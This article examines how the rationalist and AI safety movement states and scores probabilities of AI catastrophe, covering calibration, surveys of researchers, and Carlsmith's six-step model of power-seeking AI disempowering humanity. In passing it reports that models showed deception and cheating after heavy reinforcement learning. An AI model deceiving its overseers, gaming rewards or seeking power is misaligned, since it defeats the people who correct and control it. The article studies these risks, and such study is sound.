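# Epistemic humility and the calibration of catastrophe forecasts in the rationalist and AI safety movement

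## The movement, its ideal of humility, and what calibration means

The rationalist and AI safety movement is a loose network of writers, researchers, donors and company staff who think that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. They try to reason about that danger in probabilities. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, and a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is half-jokingly called their p(doom). The movement also asks its members to expect to be wrong, and to say so when they are. Critics inside and outside the movement think that its forecasts of catastrophe fall short of this standard. The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with a researcher who had resigned from the company, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic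 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Who the people are

The rationalists gather on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to teach clearer thinking. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour, and much of their money and talent has moved from causes such as malaria nets to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than either community. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The movement also includes safety researchers at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who work on the systems that the others worry about.

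These groups share people, money and reading. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer, describes researchers who credit Yudkowsky's writings with bringing them into the field, who post results on LessWrong before or instead of submitting them to journals, and who often live with, work with and date one another. Much of the funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. It had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022. A scholarly study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treats these groups as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and counts forecasting among the four practices that hold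 it together. The study distinguishes this community from the researchers and activists of "AI ethics", who stress harms that AI systems already cause.

Members of the community disagree about how likely catastrophe is, though. MIRI holds that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence soon, with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction, and it wants a worldwide moratorium. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) laid out a range of scenarios, from one in which existing techniques are already enough to one in which safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and said that the company did not know which was real.

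The company's own researchers also differ in tone about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wrote that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned" and that the hard part is still to come. Two months later his colleague Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, called himself more optimistic than he had ever been. They disagree less than their tone suggests, since Leike also regards the supervision of systems much more capable than their supervisors as unsolved. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, more optimistic than either, left his job in AI safety because he thought that current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

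Estimates of the risk show the same spread. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 answers, ranging from 5% to 95%. Commenters objected that the guest list leaned towards one circle of effective altruists. One guessed that this circle does perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and another named MIRI, the Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning and Anthropic as clusters with their own outlooks. If they are right, the true spread is probably wider still. A charge of overconfidence against "the movement" therefore needs to specify whose forecasts it means, because a person at 5% and a person at 95% may both be too sure of themselves but cannot be making the same mistake.

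### Humility as something one does

Humility is the eighth virtue in Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", a short 2006 text that people in the movement still quote. Yudkowsky defines being humble as taking "specific actions in anticipation of your own errors". He calls it "boasting of your modesty" to admit that one is fallible and then change nothing.

Yudkowsky's *The Proper Use of Humility* (December 2006) develops the idea through examples. An engineer is sure that a machine will not fail but builds in a fail-safe anyway. A student double-checks the answers to a mathematics test. Both are humble in the sense that matters, the scientific one. Another student reasons that no amount of checking can bring certainty, hands in the test unchecked and goes home to play video games. This student may feel just as humble but acts worse. A student who claims to be too lowly ever to do well,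 even with hard work, shows what Yudkowsky calls social modesty, which concerns rank. His test for scientific humility is whether a person would still do the same thing alone in a spacesuit, light years from anyone who could approve.

Yudkowsky is at least as worried about false humility as about arrogance. A creationist who asks scientists to be more open-minded about evolution, for example, is underconfident only on the topic he has chosen. Yudkowsky wrote that most appeals to humility he had met were "excuses to shrug". Because nobody can ever be certain of anything, such an excuse works equally well against every unwelcome conclusion.

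Humility in this sense therefore does not by itself raise or lower a forecast. The engineer changes the design but remains as confident as before, so both sides of the argument over AI can claim the virtue. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that taking the darkest scenarios seriously "requires humility and caution in evaluating evidence that systems are safe", which makes humility a demand on developers. A sceptic can likewise ask people who forecast extinction what they have done in case they are mistaken. The engineering cases only partly support the advocate of caution here, because Yudkowsky's example of a humble act is adding a few extra cables to a bridge, and a worldwide halt to AI development would require a much greater sacrifice.

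There is a danger in the essay's other lesson, too. Readers who have learned to hear "you should be less certain" as an excuse to shrug have a ready answer to any critic who says it, including a critic with good grounds. Yudkowsky's definition does at least supply a way of telling the cases apart, because it directs attention to what people do. (A stronger doctrine, epistemic modesty, would have people move their credences towards those of equally able people who disagree; the definition of humility does not require that.)

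Members of the movement have several habits meant to put the ideal into practice. They state credences so that later readers can see how wrong they were. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Members also open posts with an "epistemic status" line, which tells the reader how sure the author is and how much work went into the post. Anthropic hedged in a similar way in its 2023 statement, warning that its whole picture of rapid progress "may be completely wrongheaded". Members also offer bets. One commenter on the February 2026 survey asked two researchers for a bet against the early arrival of transformative AI, on terms that would suit both sides.

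They also score their own predictions. In 2017 Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically damage the future. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the survey he ran to test this. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post praised him for publishing results that did not fully support his prediction. The survey was a real test of how well he knew his colleagues' opinions, but it did not test his knowledge of AI.

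They also take back claims. Early in 2025, Leike grew nervous about the deception and cheating that appeared in models after heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and he wrote a memo about it inside Anthropic. A year later he said publicly that the memo "didn't age well" because simple countermeasures had worked better than he had feared.

These habits differ in how much a person risks by adopting them. Writers risk nothing by adding an epistemic-status note, and readers cannot easily check whether it changed anything. Bettors can lose money, and a scored prediction can embarrass its author. Yudkowsky himself noted that humility is "all too easy to profess", and that a person can answer every objection with "of course I could be wrong" and carry on exactly as before. Evidence that the movement lives by its standard therefore has to come mostly from the riskier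 habits.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Scoring needs a yardstick. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the things the forecaster called 70% likely, about 70% happen. The commonest single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for someone who was certain and wrong every time.

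Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, says 90% each time, and is right seven times. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5, and the average is 0.25. If the forecaster had said 70% each time, each success would have added 0.09 and each failure 0.49, for a total of 2.1 and an average of 0.21.

If a forecaster gives the same probability p every time, the score equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. When f is 0.7, the second term is 0.21 whatever the forecast. The difference comes from the first term, the penalty for bad calibration, which is 0.04 for a forecast of 90%.

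Someone who said 50% all ten times would receive the same penalty of 0.04 and the same final score of 0.25. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's complaint about the creationist. Too little confidence is the same kind of error as too much, and answering "who knows?" earns no credit for modesty.

Ten forecasts are a small sample, however. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten over the long run will still, by chance, get seven or fewer right in about 7% of sets of ten. That figure assumes that the ten events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts often are not. Someone who expects fast progress in general will tend to be right about all ten benchmarks or wrong about all ten, so the ten results may carry little more information than two or three.

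A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose 140 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate and says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another says 90% for 150 of the events, of which 135 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09 and can tell a listener which events to prepare for. The "Twelve Virtues" makes a related point about precision. If a quantity turns out to be 42, "between 40 and 50" and "between 1 and 100" were both correct, but the narrower answer was more useful and more likely to be wrong.

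Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of a single event cannot show it. Imagine that one person gives an event 10%, another gives it 60%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.36. But events that deserve a 60% credence fail to happen four times in ten, so the second person may have judged the evidence well. The outcome is still some evidence for trusting the first person more. The first person gave it a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.4, so it favours the first by a factor of 2.25, a modest shift that other evidence could easily outweigh. Human extinction is a single event of this sort, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

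### Three kinds of forecast and two charges

It therefore matters a great deal whether a forecast is about AI progress, particular harms or extinction. Forecasts of AI progress say when systems will reach some stated ability. There are many of them, a good number have already come due, and the tools above apply to them with little difficulty. Forecasts of particular harms say what damage AI will do along the way. Anthropic's 2023 list ranged from toxicity, bias and dishonesty in models to upheaval in employment and in the balance of power between nations. Some of these forecasts can be scored, if the forecaster was specific enough. Forecasts of extinction concern the one event with no track record.

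People's beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive are only weakly related to their beliefs about how dangerous it will be. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls the date of superintelligence "highly uncertain". The institute would not be surprised if it took two years or five, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. The briefing is nonetheless categorical that the default result is extinction. Anthropic, by contrast, thought in 2023 that very rapid progress was more likely than not, but declined to say how dangerous the result would be. Among the 59 respondents of February 2026, those who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to give a higher risk. The correlation between expected date and stated risk was weak, at −0.25, which means that differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in stated risk.

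A person's record of forecasting AI progress, including its timing, is therefore weak evidence for or against their forecast of extinction, though both sides of the public dispute are tempted to forget this.

The dispute mixes two complaints about the movement. One is that it is overconfident, with credences in catastrophe that are higher or firmer than the evidence allows. The other is that it doesn't practise the humility it professes, and that its talk of probabilities and error has no effect on its conclusions. Either could be true without the other. A forecaster might bet, keep score and retract mistakes but still be badly wrong about AI, or might hold a sensible credence and never test it. Evidence about how forecasts turn out is relevant to the first complaint, while evidence about how forecasters behave is relevant to the second.

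The exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 shows how quickly arguments about the size of a risk get mixed with judgments of conduct. Pinker had offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promised to answer those arguments, but first called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) returned to the substance in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

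In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of extinction by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment, Transformer reported. Taking the midpoints, his odds fell by a factor of about twelve. Under Bayes' rule, a revision that large requires evidence about twelve times as likely to appear in a world that survives AI as in one that does not. Dalrymple made a large change of mind in public and with numbers attached, as the "Twelve Virtues" recommends, but it is harder to judge whether he forecast well. The news about how well current models behave may have been that strong, or his earlier figure may have rested on too little evidence.

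## What people mean by a probability of doom, and how surveys ask for one

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

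Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes Hubinger's caveats. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. He took a similar view in his 2025 essay.

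Hubinger makes two claims of different strength in his reply. The first, on behalf of a "we", is that AI *could* kill everyone, which someone who puts the probability at 1% could also accept. The second is a probability that he gives only for himself. It is a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both fit it, and it covers only the death of every human by around September 2036. Coxon gave no number, and his deadline is about six years earlier, a difference that The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out.

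Because Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon, readers can easily attach his figure to Coxon's date. Hubinger's figure is 10% over ten years, and by his account the risk depends on when superintelligence arrives, so it is not spread evenly over the decade. An even spread would make the risk about 4% by the end of 2030. His own figure for 2030 could be close to zero or most of the 10%, and readers can't tell which from what he wrote.

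### Six public estimates

Few public estimates are even this specific. Many circulate in lists, such as the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The paper warns that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a more detailed estimate in a November 2026 post, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The table compares six estimates, of which only the first three are based on the speaker's own words.

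| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | about September 2036 | none stated | own post, in Fox Business |
| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | "maybe 20%" | misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | one year | none stated | own post, in Wennerberg |
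| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given | own words to Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, undated | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | none given | paraphrase by Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, undated | over 95% | "doom" | none given | none given | list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Yann LeCun, undated | under 0.01% | "doom" | none given | none given | list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

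Shlegeris's probability is twice Hubinger's and covers a tenth of the time, but the two forecasts are about different outcomes. A major war set off by misaligned AI, with billions of survivors, would fulfil Shlegeris's forecast but not Hubinger's. One person could therefore hold both views, and the two figures cannot show which man is more worried about extinction.

Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are more comparable, since both are for extinction. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gave a figure for extinction. He put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The missing deadlines still matter, because if Hinton was thinking of the whole century, his 10–20% may be a milder view than Hubinger's.

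Amodei puts the chance that things go really badly at 25%. Extinction is one way that could happen, so his credence in extinction should not exceed 25%, but it could be 20% or 1%.

Yudkowsky's figure raises a different problem, because the list leaves out a condition. *The Problem* confirms that MIRI's forecast applies only if somebody builds smarter-than-human AI. Someone who is 95% sure that such AI would cause extinction, but who sees an even chance that governments will prevent it from being built, should put extinction at about 48%. MIRI campaigns for such a halt, so quoting its figure as an unconditional forecast assumes that the campaign will fail. Still, changing the definitions would not reconcile Yudkowsky with LeCun. Their odds differ by a factor of about 190,000, so they must disagree about whether such systems are coming, what the systems would do, or both.

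Some speakers may not mean the number literally. Axios suggested that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That reading is charitable and probably true of some people. But a speaker who means only "I really don't know" cannot expect anyone to treat 10% as twice as bad as 5%.

Forecasters can word a question much more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. When the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the institute did not count it, because the models had already been released. None of the six figures in the table comes with rules for deciding what counts, so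 after a bad decade people could argue indefinitely about whether things had gone "really, really badly".

### How the figures change in retelling

Amodei's 25% was for things going very badly, which he did not limit to extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction but still lists Amodei at 10–25%. She also quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", a forecast he never made. This second error does not affect her main complaint, which is that such a number is only a hunch.

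"The next decade" and "this decade" are easy to confuse, and Shendruk was not the first to do so. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men, but opened by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". A day later, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon, who had given none, and paired it with Coxon's date, though the summary below it got the attribution right. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presented Hubinger's lower bound as a point estimate, which if anything makes him sound less worried than he was.

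The event can also change when others report a warning or forecast. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that people would suffer a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI very soon. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, turns this into a warning of extinction. Christiano connected the two only loosely, writing that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Wennerberg quotes Shlegeris's 20% for a broad class of disasters, then imagines how it would feel to believe in a "10-50% chance of human extinction next year". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents a researcher's estimate of a danger as a company's threat.

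These examples were selected, so they can't show how often reporters get such figures wrong. In most of them, the reported version describes an earlier or deadlier event than the original forecast. This matters when judging forecasts, because a reader who remembers "10% by 2030" will think in January 2031 that the forecast period is over, when Hubinger's will have more than five years left.

### How AI Impacts asks the question

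A survey removes some of this confusion by using the same wording for everyone. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run them since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

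AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team asked about extinction. The team asked every respondent about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", with five possible outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version added a limit of 100 years. The third covered the same outcome, but only if caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

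The 1,321 people who answered the general version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures for comparison with its own. With the 100-year limit, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%.

That last result is odd, because extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The narrower question should therefore never get the higher answer. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect may be smaller than a doubling suggests, because people answer in round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Wording had a much larger effect on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*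 (2026) notes that two descriptions of full human-level automation produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

The answers don't show how much of the 5% is for extinction alone, because the three direct questions combine it with disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that the extinction share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. For a policymaker, the combined event may be the right one to ask about, but newspapers shorten it to "extinction", which the survey doesn't support.

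In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance (as quoted by IFLScience). That wording cannot be right, because if more than half had answered above 10% on any question, its median would have been above 10%, and no median was. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart wrote "at least a 10% chance", which fits the medians. Many respondents evidently answered exactly 10%.

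The format of the answer may matter more than the wording of the question. AI Impacts discusses an experiment from the XPT research in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1% in an ordinary survey, and would be unlikely to enter 5%. That is a fair point about the median respondent, but it is still unclear which format better reflects what people believe, or whether many of them had a settled belief before being asked.

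The median probability that surveyed researchers give to an "extremely bad" outcome has barely changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 5% for 2016, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 5% for 2022. The 2023 figure was also 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, reports 2% from 296 researchers surveyed in 2019. AI changed enormously between 2016 and 2023, so this steadiness is a little suspicious. It may reflect a stable judgment, or people may just write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

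All these answers also predate the systems that alarmed Hubinger. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The number of respondents fell by over 40%. Grace says tens of thousands of people did not take part, which would put the response rate below 10%.

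### Medians, means and the people who did not answer

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and four of the ten give at least 10%, so this invented group looks much like the real one. The two highest answers make up 120 of the 163 percentage points in the total. Without the highest answer, the mean would fall to about 9% and the median would stay at 5%.

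"Researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" can therefore both be accurate, and neither describes a consensus. The median, 5%, is the estimate of the person in the middle, and it would be the same if everyone above the middle were certain of doom. The mean, 16%, reflects how high each estimate is, but a small group with high estimates can raise it considerably. IFLScience wrongly called the 5% a "mean". Medians for a set of outcomes also need not add up to 100%. In 2016 the median probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80% even though the outcomes cover every possibility.

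Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) received no response from 85% of the people invited. A commenter argued that many AI researchers are unconcerned about the risk, may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. If the bias were fairly strong, with researchers who would say 10% or more twice as likely to take part as everyone else, a 41% share among respondents would correspond to about 26% of the people invited. In the group of ten, the same correction would lower the median from 5% to about 3.5% and the mean from 16% to 11%.

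AI Impacts has evidence that the bias is weaker than that. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered payment. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher risks, so their underrepresentation would lower the survey's risk estimates. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two of them said they wanted, among other reasons, to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

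Self-selected audiences can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event, they answered a slightly altered version of the general question, and their mean was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. Self-selection is the most likely reason, though the Harvard audience also answered more than two years after the researchers. Enthusiasts presumably did not dominate the AI Impacts survey, since its median was 5%.

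AI Impacts' best defence against the charge of sample bias is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers cannot have produced that figure. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But the result also weakens any appeal to the authority of experts, because people who had thought little about the question gave the same median as the whole group.

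## Building an estimate by multiplying steps

A researcher who answers 5% on a survey does not have to explain the number. One way to show the reasoning behind such an estimate is to list what would have to happen before a catastrophe, give each step a probability and multiply. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

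The arithmetic uses a basic rule of probability: the chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Every number after the first is therefore an estimate of how likely a step is if all the earlier steps have already happened. Much of the dispute about the method is over whether people can really imagine being in that situation.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how power over people would help them. He estimated a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. He based this on his general view of AI progress and invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

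He thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build such systems if they were feasible. Most of the other 20% was for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the same work just as well.

He found the premise about alignment harder to judge. He gave a 40% chance that it would be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would seek power this way but still look attractive enough to deploy. He expected full control over a system's goals to be very difficult. But he also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that testing should reveal many problems, and that companies would have legal and commercial reasons not to release a system they distrusted.

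If alignment turns out to be that hard, he put a 65% chance on deployed systems seeking power and doing more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He did not go higher because he expected smaller accidents to make people more cautious first. He then put a 40% chance on the damage growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance on that being an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% reflects moral doubt, since someone might think that the AI systems would make good use of the future.

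0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit the six premises. He acknowledged that the result was rough. When he used low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. That range covers much of the disagreement within the movement, so the estimate does little to resolve it. The list of premises is more useful because two people can go through it and find which ones they disagree on.

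### The revision and the reviews

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he left the probabilities for the six steps unchanged. In a later essay, he explained the problem with his original total of 5%. He had put 65% on the systems being built, so the total implied a risk of only about 8% if they were. That meant being 92% sure that humanity would be fine when faced with "a machine that outstrips human intelligence in science, strategy, persuasion, power", and he expected to be much more scared than that.

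Carlsmith's reasoning relies on the Bayesian constraint that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. Someone whose credence is 1% should think it at most 50% likely that it will ever reach 2%. If Carlsmith expects to become more worried on average, he should already be more worried.

But expecting to feel afraid is evidence about the machines only if the fear will track something real. Carlsmith recognized this. A person with a phobia of flying, for example, knows that boarding the plane will raise their estimate of a crash, but should not raise it in advance. He still decided to trust his future self, because that self will have seen much more. That decision rests on a judgment about his own temperament, which a reader need not share. The division is harder to reject. Anyone who gives one probability for catastrophe and another for the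 technology has implied a third, the probability of catastrophe once the technology exists, and should check whether they believe it.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to go through the same argument. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers who agreed to publish, and their estimates were very far apart. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He later called even that too generous, and doubted that anyone can sensibly estimate the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI used a three-premise version from the report's appendix, where Carlsmith had given the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's estimate.

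The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked superforecasters about the six premises. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews, and a larger group debated the questions on a shared platform before giving final estimates in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared their medians with his own estimates. Each running product in the table is an answer multiplied by all those above it.

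| Step, given all the steps above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
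| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would come, and more pessimistic about aligning them. After four steps their estimates are close, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after a trillion-dollar disaster, and whether losing control for good would be as bad as Carlsmith thinks. Comparing only their final estimates of 5% and 1% would not show this. With Carlsmith's last two answers, the superforecasters' product would have been 4%. Carlsmith regards the final question as largely one of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for less. The main forecasting disagreement is therefore over the fifth step, where he thought recovery from such a disaster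 somewhat more likely than not and they thought it nearly certain.

The superforecasters also estimated the chance that all six premises would hold, and said 1%. Multiplying their own answers gives 0.2%, five times less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky would have predicted a gap in that direction. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver's headline figure was 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

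Yudkowsky blames three errors. People forget that the probability of each stage is conditional on the earlier ones, or they remember this but fail to imagine how much they would have learned by that stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities and leave out other routes to the same outcome.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can make the product of several likely steps too low. If each of six steps is really 90% likely and a cautious person says 80%, the product comes out at 26% instead of 53%. The proportional error grows with each added step, so a sceptic can push almost any claim towards zero by dividing it into more steps. The bias reverses when a step is nearly impossible. Someone who says 10% because 0.1% sounds arrogant makes the product a hundred times too high.

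Forgetting to condition each step on the earlier ones matters most when one unknown fact affects several steps. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with both values equally likely. If the two uncertainties are independent, the product is 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.01 with equal chance, and the average is 0.25, the same as multiplying 0.5 by 0.5. If the same fact determines both probabilities, so that both are 0.9 or both are 0.1, the product is either 0.81 or 0.01 and the average is 0.41.

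The average chance that six such steps all succeed is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they move together. In Trump's case, the hidden fact might be whether he was an effective campaigner. A forecaster who conditioned properly would then have given him 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the others, because each success is evidence that he was effective. After four successes, this forecaster would have given him an 81% chance of passing the last two, not far from the markets' 74%. The 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, so the closeness is partly luck.

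Yudkowsky picked the case when Trump was already winning, and admitted that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. One large miss can't show that the method usually misleads. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, will work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had implied there were errors without identifying any. One of them quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, who recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time.

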